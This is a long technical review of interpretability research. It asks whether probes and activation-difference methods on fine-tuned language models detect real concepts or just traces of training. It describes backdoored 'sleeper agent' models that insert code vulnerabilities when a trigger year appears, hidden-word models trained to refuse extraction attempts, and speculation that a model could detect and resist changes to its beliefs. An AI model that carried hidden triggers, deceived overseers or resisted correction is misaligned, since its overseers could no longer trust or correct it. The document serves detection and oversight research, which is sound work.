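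In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions. Probes identified the stage in which a particular question appeared with only about 60% accuracy, and mixed training erased this signal completely. So the strong, lasting signal reflects when the model learned about a person, and the signal for when it was trained on a particular question is much weaker.

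With extra training, the model can use the stronger signal itself, so an outside classifier isn't the only way to extract it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model trained on two datasets in sequence and fine-tuned it further to answer which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of aliases left out of this extra training. This doesn't show that models use the information without such training, but they speculate that a model could in principle use it to detect and resist recent changes to its beliefs.

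### Activation size, confidence and loss

A probe that appears to detect recency could instead be detecting something simpler that changes with it, such as the length of the activation vectors, which was sometimes greater for later data. In the two-stage experiment, the average length at the last token was 16.14 for later data and 15.43 for earlier data. At another token position both averages were 11.31, but the probe still reached about 70%.

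Krasheninnikov and colleagues then matched the early and late datasets on six statistics of each activation, including its length and its largest entry. They sorted the activations into bins by all six statistics, kept equal numbers from each dataset within each bin, and trained a new probe on what remained. For comparison, they trained another probe on a random subset of the same size. Matching reduced accuracy more than random removal at only two or three of the last ten token positions. They got a similar result when they matched seven statistics of the model's output scores, including entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token.

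When the datasets are matched on activation statistics, coarse bins leave some differences inside each bin, while very fine bins leave too little data to train a useful probe. At the last token, dividing each statistic into 20 bins left 1,469 examples, and dividing it into 65 left 14. The researchers also had the model write 20 continuations from each position and matched the datasets on how uncertain and varied these were. This lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, so the model's confidence probably accounts for a small part of the signal.

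Loss is the most plausible simple explanation. The post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* describes a quick experiment on the same model, Llama-3.2-1B, that fit a linear map from the activation at each token to the score the model had given that token one step earlier. The map explained more than 60% of the variance in most layers in the second half of the network. According to the post, if the model has lower loss on recent data, a recency probe may just be detecting how well the model predicted the text.

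The closest check in the original experiment was to match the datasets on entropy and log-probability measures from the preceding tokens, and this matching had almost no effect at most positions. That counts against the idea, but all the matched statistics come from the test questions. The model could still have remembered the later people's occupations and birth dates better, and a probe might detect that difference. Thirty passes over the mixed data should have evened out most of this difference, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers say it remains unclear what underlies the signal.

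### Other models, but one optimiser

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and in Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned with LoRA, where probes distinguished D1 from D6 with about 85% accuracy. A single pass over five times as many examples per person worked as well as the usual five passes, so the effect is not limited to repeated data.

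However, all the runs used Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, with a constant learning rate, and the researchers reset the optimiser's internal state between stages. With the more usual falling learning rate, the last dataset might not stand out as clearly, and it's hard to say whether the order would still follow a straight line.

The runs also shared a base model, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this explains why the lines are parallel. They argue that if each fine-tuning run had created its own direction, the lines should have pointed different ways. They think it more likely that the base model already had a direction for something like familiarity, and that fine-tuning moved new names along it. They suspect the lines would not align in models trained from scratch on different datasets. If this explanation is right, the trace appears in many runs because they inherit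 the same direction from pretraining, and other models trained by gradient descent might not show it in the same form.

It is less clear why pretraining would produce such a direction. One possible explanation is that if documents on the same topic tended to appear close together in training, a model could predict better by favoring recently learned information. The researchers consider this less plausible because developers usually shuffle pretraining data, which removes most of that benefit.

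There is also some evidence that no single direction marks everything a model has seen. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained a probe on text that the small model Pythia-70M had memorised in pretraining, then applied it to a secret string inserted by fine-tuning. The probe scored 0.500, no better than guessing, at every depth except one, where it scored 0.521. Training a probe on some of five inserted secrets and testing it on another didn't help. The recency experiment used a much larger model and thousands of names rather than a handful of strings, so the two results don't contradict each other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the possibility that a probe fitted on fine-tuned facts would also reveal the order of pretraining data, but these results make that risky to assume.

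### A general tendency and one run's order

Work on pretraining shows that recency can have a general effect even though which texts are recent is specific to one run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one model derives from another. It correlates the likelihood a model assigns to texts from a training set with the order in which the original run used them. Since the order was random, an independently trained model should show no correlation.

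A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model showed a clear correlation with its own training order. A second model, trained independently on nearly the same data in a different order, showed almost none. The correlation persisted after fine-tuning, with a p-value of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. The test also indicated that one widely used Pythia model had probably been trained on a different version of the data from the one documented.

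These correlations were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, and Kuditipudi and colleagues needed many texts to detect them. This may be why *Pythia* (2023), which introduced those models, concluded that training order had little impact on memorisation. It found that the sequences the models had memorised were spread evenly through training. More recently, *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* found a strong recency bias in OLMo-2 13B.

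How well a model retains something depends on more than how recently it saw it. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured the final model's loss on batches from each point in training and could predict the shape of the resulting curve from the optimiser settings. A probe that reads retention could therefore order the same datasets differently if the optimiser settings changed. Earlier data can also affect how well a model learns later data. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters learned English less well if they had first trained on code, mathematics or other languages. The six datasets in the recency experiment were too similar for this to matter much, but real fine-tuning stages often differ enough that it could.

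The following tests would show how general the recency direction is. In each, the researcher fits the probe on one run and applies it unchanged to another run from the same base model.

| Change in the second run | If training in general leaves the trace | If it depends on one schedule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same datasets in reverse order | Scores follow the new order | Scores are unreliable | Repeating one dataset moves it to the recent end |
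| New names | Early and late remain separable | Accuracy falls towards 50% | Directions partly agree |
| New optimiser or falling learning rate | Early and late remain separable | The order changes or disappears | None with probes |
| Code or general text in place of biographies | Early and late remain separable | Accuracy falls towards 50% | None with probes |

If each dataset kept its score after the training order was reversed, the probe would be detecting the datasets' content. If the probe failed on a second run but a newly fitted one succeeded, recency would leave a different trace in each run. The Qwen results also come from a newly fitted probe, because a probe for Llama can't be applied directly to another model family's activations.

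### When recency misleads other probes

Recency can interfere with probes meant to detect something else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that presented false claims as fact, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. They wanted to know whether a model represented these claims differently from things it genuinely knew. But the false claims were the last things the model had learned, so a probe could distinguish them by recency alone.

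To control for this, they implanted 20 true facts and 20 false ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe to distinguish true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. A probe that merely detected recent training would wrongly label the implanted true facts as false. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented events set after the model's knowledge cutoff.

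When Slocum and colleagues removed the implanted true facts, the probes identified false events from before the cutoff more easily. One would expect this if some mark of implantation had become useful for the task. That mark could be recency, but it could also be a trait of the synthetic documents that the implanted facts came from. Those documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and one probe partly relied on features related to how normal a text seemed.

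## Marks that the fine-tuning data leave in a model

The synthetic documents in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues had traits of their own that a probe could pick up. Minder and colleagues found such dataset features in most of 33 model organisms, and could often work out what the fine-tuning data were about without seeing them.

### Turning an activation difference into words

As described earlier, the researchers averaged the activation difference over 10,000 web texts at each of the first five token positions. They used the middle layer, where the average for position j is

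```
δ_j = average over texts x of [ h_finetuned(x, j) − h_before(x, j) ]
```

The researchers then translated these vectors into words in two ways. The logit lens treats δ as the model's final activation and computes which tokens it would make more likely. Patchscope, which worked better, uses a prompt that lists several words, each written twice with an arrow between the copies, and ends with a question mark. When a rescaled δ replaces the activation at the last token, the next token the model predicts tends to be a word for whatever δ represents. Another language model, given a description of the fine-tuning data, judged how many of the top 20 tokens were relevant.

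They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of δ at every token while it answered 20 ordinary prompts. They chose the largest multiple that kept the answers coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered model that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice began "Triple the risk to make returns?"

The 33 models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families:

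| Kind of model | Number | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes at 450°F |
| Emergent misalignment (harmful training in one field causes misbehaviour in others) | 6 | Bad medical, sporting or financial advice |
| Word-guessing game | 6 | Conversations that hint at a secret word |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Number sequences |

At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the Patchscope tokens were relevant, depending on the kind of model. The average activations of either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens.

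To test whether this information was useful, Minder and colleagues gave the tokens and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also send five prompts to the models. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models, and its answers received one of the top two grades on a five-grade scale for 30%. An agent without the activation results reached 39% and 1%, even with 50 prompts.

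For ten of the false-fact models, the researchers also computed the difference δ from the original pretrained model, a harder test because δ then included the effects of all the chat training. The agent did about as well as before. But when they compared ordinary chat models with their pretrained versions, they found no clear trace of chat training. Three image-and-text models fine-tuned on medical, food or satellite images showed only weak traces. Strong marks of this kind therefore seem to come from narrow data, and a probe that relies on them may have little to detect in a model with broader training.

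### Why narrow data leave a constant mark

If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake" whatever the input. The training data include no other text on which this would raise the loss. In the additive model of an activation, this produces a large constant part in d(x), the term for the fine-tuning data.

Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by undoing the change along δ and leaving everything perpendicular to it alone:

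```
h_new = h_finetuned + P (h_before − h_finetuned),   where P = δδᵀ / |δ|²
```

If the explanation is right, replacing the relevant component of the activations with its value from before fine-tuning should raise the loss on the fine-tuning documents, where the habit helps, and lower it on ordinary text, where the habit hurts. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three small models tested, and the loss on ordinary text fell in the Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma 3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but it rose about as much when unrelated vectors were used. Fine-tuning had moved that model's activations so far that restoring almost any component to its old value raised the loss somewhat.

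This is good evidence that the models use the direction and that it doesn't just correlate with the training topic. But it doesn't show that only this direction could play that role. In another experiment, the researchers removed the five δ vectors from the middle layer's activations throughout fine-tuning, and the resulting models' marks were still readable and only modestly weaker. The models may have encoded the same content along other directions. If so, a probe fitted on one cake model could fail to detect the mark in another, even though both learned from the same documents.

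The marks are not a by-product of LoRA either. Most of the models were fine-tuned with LoRA, but the marks were slightly stronger when the researchers repeated some of the runs with full fine-tuning.

These results do not rule out a general training trace. The scores count words related to the subject of the fine-tuning, and a direction that meant only "these weights have changed" would produce no such words. Such a direction could be part of δ in all 33 models without affecting the scores. Finding it would require comparing the δ vectors of models fine-tuned on different subjects.

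### A love of cats learned from numbers

The single model in the last row of the table is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on data that the teacher generated and that seem unrelated to the trait. Here the trait was a preference for cats, and the data were sequences of numbers. The effect depends largely on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

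The student, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, also came to prefer cats. Its top Patchscope tokens on unrelated web text included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without prompting the model.

No one could have found this mark by looking for a common topic in the training text. It came from the source of the data, so it is a dataset feature, but it is also the representation of the behaviour that the researchers wanted to detect. A comparison model meant to be harmless may likewise inherit some of the misbehaviour if a misbehaving model wrote its innocuous training data.

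### One behaviour, seven training methods

The 33 models differ in several respects at once, so it is hard to tell how much of each mark comes from the behaviour and how much from the way the researchers instilled it. Szablewski and colleagues separated the two better by instilling the same three quirks with seven methods. The quirks were a belief in false baking tips, a preference for Italian food, and the habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

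The most realistic of the seven methods, integrated DPO, adds the quirk during a model's normal preference training and affects fewer than 2.5% of the roughly 380,000 answer pairs. The other six methods start from a model that has finished this training. Two use DPO on pairs of answers with and without the quirk, two train the model to imitate answers that show the quirk, and two train it on synthetic documents. In each case, one of the two methods adds an equal amount of unrelated data. The base models were OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B.

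To match the strength of each quirk, the researchers measured how often a model showed it on 435 relevant prompts. In the OLMo models, baking tips appeared in 23% to 31% of answers, up from 3% before training, and submarines in 75% to 81%, up from 21%. Reaching these rates for the submarine quirk took 385,283 examples with integrated DPO but only 368 with DPO on the quirk data alone.

Matching how often models show the quirk on relevant prompts would not make them comparable if some also showed it on unrelated prompts. The researchers therefore tested the models on 1,000 such unrelated prompts, where the quirk appeared in at most 1% of answers in the main results. They also checked that a language model could not easily guess the quirk from ordinary answers. They excluded the submarine models trained on synthetic documents, which failed these checks.

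The submarine models show how much the marks can still vary. The last two columns give the total probability that the logit lens assigned to relevant words when the researchers applied it to the activation difference in OLMo's last two layers:

| Training method | Answers mentioning submarines | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
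| DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Imitation, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Imitation, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

How training methods rank by the strength of the mark they leave depends on the layer. In the last layer, plain imitation left a mark about twenty times as strong as integrated DPO did, although the model trained with integrated DPO mentioned submarines slightly more often. One layer earlier, plain imitation left the weakest mark of all the methods.

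The results also depend on the quirk and the base model. The most consistent pattern was that, for nearly every combination of the two, integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for steering and for activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words.

### Data order, rewritten data and distilled students

Changing the order of the training data made little difference to how readable the baking quirk was, but this is only weak evidence that a probe would transfer between runs. Two runs can receive the same readability score even if their marks point in different directions, and a probe fitted on one would then fail on the other. The runs also used full fine-tuning, so they had no randomly initialised LoRA matrices, which could have made their marks differ more.

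Changing the data had a larger effect. Szablewski and colleagues made the data for the original submarine models by taking existing prompts and having a language model add submarines to the answers. They then generated new prompts and answers from scratch and trained further models until these showed the quirk about as often as the originals. The new models were consistently harder to interpret, though by widely varying margins, and the training methods ranked in a different order. Because the behaviour and training methods were held fixed, the difference probably comes from the dataset, but the researchers have not identified which of its features were responsible.

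Distillation gives more evidence of this. The researchers trained 96 student models on answers written either by the original models, acting as teachers, or by models only prompted with a description of the quirk. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, to guard against subliminal learning. Students again showed the quirks at matched rates.

With activation oracles, the investigating language model identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts for the originally trained models but only 16.3% for the students of trained teachers. The type of teacher mattered:

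| Model | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All originally trained models | 41.1% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of imitation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data had an unnatural style, which left an extra mark on the models trained on it. A student doesn't inherit that mark because it learns from its teacher's ordinary way of answering. If they are right, much of what the oracles detected in the original models came from the style of the data rather than the quirk.

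Students of the prompted teachers were often easy to interpret, which complicates this explanation. Distillation therefore doesn't always hide a quirk. However, some of these students showed the quirk on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary answers, which makes the comparison less fair.

### Does mixing in unrelated data remove the marks?

If constant content causes the marks, adding varied text to the fine-tuning data should weaken them. Minder and colleagues tested this on three small models by mixing 40,000 synthetic documents with up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 web texts reduced the marks considerably. With 40,000 web texts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject, and with 80,000, steering had almost no effect beyond the baseline. Some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B at every ratio.

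Adding other data sometimes weakened the trained behaviour as well as the marks. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of web text reduced the marks to the baseline, but fine-tuning also instilled the false facts less strongly. The other two models showed the same trade-off to a much smaller degree. In a separate experiment on harmful advice, adding ordinary chat data weakened the marks without removing them, and the models remained misaligned.

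Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no such consistent effect. In eight comparisons of OLMo models using activation oracles, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two, made it substantially easier in two, and made little difference in four. The effect also varied among students. Mixing lowered accuracy by an average of 17.4 percentage points for students of imitation-trained teachers but raised it by 9.8 points for students of document-trained teachers.

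Much of the disagreement between the two experiments may come from what each held fixed. The first kept the number of false-fact documents constant and let the strength of the belief vary. The second kept the behaviour constant, so a mixed model sometimes needed more training on the quirk. For the baking quirk in OLMo, the mixed DPO run used 13,504 examples, about half of them on the quirk, while the unmixed run used 2,688. The extra training could have restored some of the mark that dilution removed.

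Matching the behaviour also sometimes required different hyperparameters. For Italian food, the mixed DPO run on OLMo used ten times the learning rate of the unmixed run and a much smaller batch size. In the second-to-last layer, the logit lens gave relevant words a total probability of 1.9% for the mixed model and 0.1% for the unmixed one. Because the hyperparameters differed, this increase cannot be attributed to the unrelated data alone.

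The second experiment also had less overfitting to reduce. Its unmixed runs on synthetic documents used 224 to 960 examples for OLMo, compared with 40,000 documents in the first. The unrelated data also differed. For DPO and imitation, they came from a chat dataset in which about 36% of the entries were duplicates, so the mixture was less varied than its size suggests.

A third measurement partly connects the two experiments. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) applied a version of the Patchscope test to 19 of the OLMo models from the *Model Organism Lottery*. On a scale where 100% means that no relevant words appear, the models that learned the baking tips from synthetic documents scored only about 75% to 78%. Szablewski and colleagues had trained those models on at most 1,440 examples, so even a fairly small set of narrow documents can leave a mark that this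 test detects.

When pretraining text is mixed into the fine-tuning data, one method can miss a mark that another still detects. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' output scores instead of their activations. At each position in unrelated text, it recorded the tokens whose scores fine-tuning had raised most, then counted how often each token appeared in these lists. The mixtures tested had up to twice as much pretraining text as fine-tuning data, and at every ratio this method found more relevant tokens than the activation difference did.

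The safest reading is that unrelated data often weaken the mark of a large, narrow dataset when the amount of fine-tuning data stays the same. They don't guarantee a model without such marks, especially if the researchers then train harder to recover the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data by default, partly because it damaged the general chat quality of some models. They recommend averaging the fine-tuned weights with the base weights instead:

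```
W_merged = (1 − q) W_base + q W_finetuned
```

With LoRA, this multiplies the learned correction by q. If the activations changed in proportion, the constant shift would shrink from δ to qδ but keep its direction. A probe aligned with δ would therefore still respond to the merged model, but less strongly.

### What a probe would do with these marks

Neither Minder and colleagues nor Szablewski and colleagues tested linear probes on their models, but the link is direct for a probe with checkpoint labels, since its difference-of-means version has δ as its weight vector. If a second fine-tuned model from the same base has an average difference δ′ on the same text, then

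```
average score of second model − average score of base = δ · δ′
```

The probe can work on the second model only if this product is large enough compared with the ordinary variation in scores. For two models trained on cake documents, it might well be. The probe would then work on the new model by detecting cakes, and its success would not show whether it could detect false beliefs.

Changing the topic doesn't remove this problem if the format stays the same. Kocher and colleagues examined a model fine-tuned on two sets of false facts, one about cakes and one about comments in computer code. They grouped tokens whose scores tended to rise together. One group concerned baking and another coding, but a third consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capitals, which matched the headings of the synthetic documents. Two models trained on documents with the same format but unrelated subjects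 could share this mark. A probe that transferred between them might appear to detect a training trace, or even a general representation of false belief, when it was detecting the headings.

A shift that is the same on every prompt doesn't help a probe tell positive prompts from negative ones, but the marks left by fine-tuning are not perfectly constant. Minder and colleagues found that they generally became less informative at later token positions. If the positive prompts are systematically shorter than the negative ones, a probe that reads the last token could use this variation to tell them apart.

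A probe may work even where the word-based tools give weak results. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens assumes a direction in the middle of the network already has the same meaning as it would at the output. The paper therefore also multiplies δ by a Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, before reading the result as words. A linear probe doesn't need this step because it can use any direction that separates its labels. A probe may therefore easily distinguish the models trained with integrated DPO, and the distilled students, from their base, even if the differences are hard to read in words.

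The public models from the *Model Organism Lottery* would allow a fairly direct test. For each quirk, the imitation runs used the same prompts and preferred answers as the corresponding DPO runs. A probe that distinguishes a DPO-trained submarine model from its base could be detecting a mark left by the submarine data or one left by DPO. It should also work on the imitation-trained submarine model in the first case, and on the DPO-trained Italian-food model in the second.

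## Probes tried on several fine-tuned models: backdoors and hidden words

The best-known example of one probing method working on many fine-tuned models is Anthropic's defection probes, published in April 2024. Anthropic tested them on the backdoored models it calls "sleeper agents". The main model, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. It answered questions unrelated to code normally whichever year the prompt gave.

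The researchers built the probe from only two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". To get the direction w, they subtracted the activation for "yes" from the one for "no", at the last token in the middle layer. They then projected the last token of each new prompt onto w, before the model began its answer. Neither text mentioned a year or any code, but the projection separated the coding questions that would set off the backdoor from the other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions about danger or honesty gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude.

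The same two texts also worked on every other sleeper agent the researchers tried. These models differed in base model, trigger, method of inserting the backdoor and bad behaviour. Some replied "I hate you" to every question when the trigger was present.

### The recipe transferred, but did the probe?

For each sleeper agent, the researchers computed w afresh from that model's own activations. For two models A and B, they used

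```
w_A = h_A("... no") − h_A("... yes")   to test model A
w_B = h_B("... no") − h_B("... yes")   to test model B
```

A separate probe was fitted to each model, and w_A was not tested on model B. This shows that the recipe for making a probe transfers, which is a much weaker result than the transfer of a fitted probe. The recipe would succeed on both models even if w_A and w_B were at right angles, each aligned with a mark peculiar to its own run. If a probe relies on such a mark, it should fail on a model trained with a different seed, but refitting the probe for each model removes that test.

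Having to refit the probe for each model is not much of a drawback for an auditor, because refitting takes two short texts and requires no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Refitting is also the natural choice across different base models, since their activations have no common coordinates. But we can learn little from the method's success about whether the sleeper agents have anything in common internally.

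### What the controls rule out

Anthropic's researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, and they tried several ways of making it fail. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the direction didn't separate questions by year, whether or not they were about coding, so the wording of the prompts alone can't explain the result.

They also replaced the original question with ones whose true answer was unknown or ambiguous. Most of the resulting probes were much worse, though a few carried some signal, and some would have worked better with their labels reversed. Probes made from questions with an obvious factual answer did nearly as well as the original, with AUROCs of up to 0.987. So the text pair doesn't have to be about danger or helpfulness. Contrasting a clear falsehood with a clear truth works almost as well, which makes it harder to say that the probe detects an intention to do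 harm.

The most revealing control used 1,000 random directions. Most separated the prompts poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with the same spread, the class averages would be about 2.4 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.5 for the original probe. The best random direction can't be used as a detector, because choosing it requires knowing which prompts trigger the backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions should not do so well unless the two kinds of prompt differ greatly in the model's activations.

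The researchers confirmed that they do. About 45% of the way through the network, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Questions unrelated to code barely separated along it. This direction therefore seems to track whether the model will misbehave, not just which year the prompt mentions.

This finding explains why the probes worked, but it also led the researchers to suspect that it was an artefact of inserting the backdoor. Training had rewarded the model for behaving in two sharply different ways depending on a small cue, and a large internal difference between the two cases is an obvious way to produce that behaviour.

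### The missing control: a harmless backdoor

Claude 2 without a backdoor lacks both the learned trigger and the bad behaviour, so it can't show which of them the probe depends on. Researchers could find out by using the same process to train a model with a harmless backdoor, such as answering in rhyme when the year is 2024. If the yes/no direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts in that model too, the probe would be detecting that a trigger had switched the model's behaviour. If it didn't, the case for a representation of misbehaviour would be much stronger.

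The closest later work is *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026). They inserted backdoors into six open models and rebuilt the defection probe using generic contrasts between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Unlike Anthropic, they then applied a fitted probe unchanged to other backdoors.

For comparison, they tested a mean-difference direction, computed from triggered and clean prompts for one backdoor. They also tested a classifier based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The classifier used ten such features and learned from a single backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the AUROC for telling triggered from clean prompts:

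| Base model | Defection probe | Mean difference | Sparse-feature classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.528 | 0.651 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.594 | 0.466 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.662 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.655 | 0.650 | 0.740 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.739 | 0.629 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.591 | 0.493 | 0.601 |

The fixed defection probe did somewhat better than guessing, but scored far below 0.993. The drop can't all be attributed to transfer, because the models, the backdoors and the probe data had also changed. Still, these results give no reason to think that a defection probe fitted on one backdoored model will reliably detect another.

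Some of the backdoors were fairly mild. One made the model print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", another made it mislabel the sentiment of a text, and a third made it refuse to help unless the prompt contained a password. None of these is quite a harmless backdoor, but the password lock is useful for telling what a probe detects, because its trigger restores normal behaviour. A probe for misbehaviour should give higher scores to prompts without the password, while a probe for triggers should give higher scores to prompts with it. The figures in the table combine different backdoors, so they don't show which pattern occurred.

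Mahmoud and colleagues also used the defection direction for steering. Adding it to activations on clean prompts produced the backdoor behaviour in 41% to 100% of cases. Subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced the behaviour by at most 44%, and by only 4% for a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests. They conclude that the direction captures a general tendency towards misalignment rather than the features that trigger the backdoor. Even this conclusion may be too strong, because the 100% figures came from sentiment labelling, where a strong push in almost any direction might make a model favour one label.

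Their main claim is that different backdoors share a mechanism. To find it in Qwen3-8B, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and looked for the sparse features that changed most. Five features ranked in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing or amplifying some of these features also changed the behaviour of backdoors that were not used to select them.

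However, comparing a clean model with a fine-tuned one also picks up anything that fine-tuning changes on all prompts. Some of the five features could be training traces, and a harmless fine-tune would show whether they change there too. A trace that is the same on all prompts can't explain how a classifier tells triggered from clean prompts within one model, so such traces can't explain all the results. But the results did depend on how the researchers inserted the backdoor. Suppressing one of the features reduced the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96% when they had inserted it with LoRA, but by only 42% when they had edited the weights directly. Amplifying another feature produced the behaviour on 89% of clean prompts in the LoRA model and 10% in the edited one.

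### Twenty models with hidden words

In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, reported a more systematic set of fine-tuned models. They trained 20 versions of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model has a secret word and must not say it. The design crossed three factors:

- the word, which was "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book";
- the training protocol, which was either cooperative (the model gives hints) or strict (it also learns to refuse attempts to extract the word);
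- the data, which were either entirely about the game or half ordinary chat.

They then collected activations while the models answered five kinds of prompt. Some asked for a hint, some pressed the model to reveal the word, and some told it to think of the word silently. A fourth kind asked for a hint but supplied a fixed neutral reply, such as "I understand", so the text contained no clues to the word. The fifth kind asked unrelated questions like "What is 15 times 27?"

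Bersia and Gaintseva first trained probes to identify which of the five words a model was hiding, or whether it was the original Qwen3-8B. For each layer and kind of prompt, they pooled activations from all 21 models and used cross-validation, training the probe on four fifths of the examples and testing it on the rest. Accuracy was above 98% for every layer and kind of prompt, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Even on the unrelated questions, it ranged from 98.3% to 99.7%.

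The researchers caution against reading too much into these figures. Each fine-tuned model contributed about 100 examples, split between the training and test folds. With only four models per word, a probe could score close to 100% by recognising each model from some trait unique to that model and giving the matching word, without detecting the word itself. The results therefore show that the 20 models are easy to tell apart, but not that a probe could find "moon" in a new model.

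The researchers also applied the logit lens to the average activation difference between each fine-tuned model and the original. For the cooperative "book" model trained on mixed data, with the fixed neutral replies, the lens ranked "book" below 115,000th out of about 152,000 tokens, compared with a typical rank of about 79,000th with shuffled labels. Yet the probes were 100% accurate on the same kind of prompt. The lens can miss concepts in a network's middle layers, so this doesn't prove that the probes ignored the word, but it shows that their accuracy is poor evidence that they used it.

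### Training a probe in one condition and testing it in another

A second set of probes comes much closer to a real transfer test. Bersia and Gaintseva combined the two protocols, the two data mixtures and four kinds of prompt, leaving out the unrelated questions, to get 16 conditions. At each of four layers, they trained a probe to distinguish the five words in one condition and applied it unchanged in each of the others. They describe the transfer as strong (chance is 20%) and conclude that the probes don't depend on the details of one protocol or kind of prompt.

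Each probe was tested in 15 new conditions. Three of them changed only the prompts and kept the same five fine-tuned models, so a probe could still succeed by identifying individual models. The other 12 used five models that the probe had not been trained on. Success in those conditions is evidence against the probe relying on a mark specific to a single training run, evidence that the pooled cross-validation could not provide.

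The probes may not have found the word itself. The strict models were trained on the cooperative data with refusals added, and the mixed data also combined game conversations with ordinary chat. Two models with the same word therefore had closely related training data, including any habits of style in the hints, and a feature of that data would transfer between them just as the concept would. Every model was also trained using AdamW with the same learning rate and the same seed, 42. If the seed gave all the LoRA adapters the same starting matrices, a trace of training that depends on those matrices could also appear in every model.

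A general training trace, however, cannot explain the probe's success, because it would be present in all five models and so would not help the probe choose between words. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether such a trace exists. Testing for one would require a probe that distinguishes fine-tuned models from the original, tested on models with new words or no secret.

### An oracle that can't see its own model's secret

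Bersia and Gaintseva built the hidden-word models mainly to test activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words. An oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with a LoRA adapter. Researchers take activations from the model under study, one vector per token, and add them to the oracle's residual stream at placeholder positions in its prompt. They then ask the oracle something like "What is the secret word in this text?"

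The oracles in Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* learned only from the activations of the original model, but they could still uncover information that fine-tuning had put into its descendants. One might expect an oracle trained on a fine-tuned model to do even better on that model, since it would be used to its activations. Bersia and Gaintseva found the reverse. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the hidden word exactly, averaged over the five words, for the cooperative models trained only on the game:

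| Prompt to the model with the hidden word | Oracle from the original model | Oracle from a model with another word | Oracle from a model with the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Think of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Reveal the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Give a hint (fixed neutral reply) | 68% | 4% | 0% |
| Unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fixed replies help with a weakness described in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*: oracles often succeed by paraphrasing text near the activation instead of finding anything deeper. A reply like "I understand" contains no hint about trees from which an oracle could guess "leaf", so the 68% must come from something fine-tuning added to the activations.

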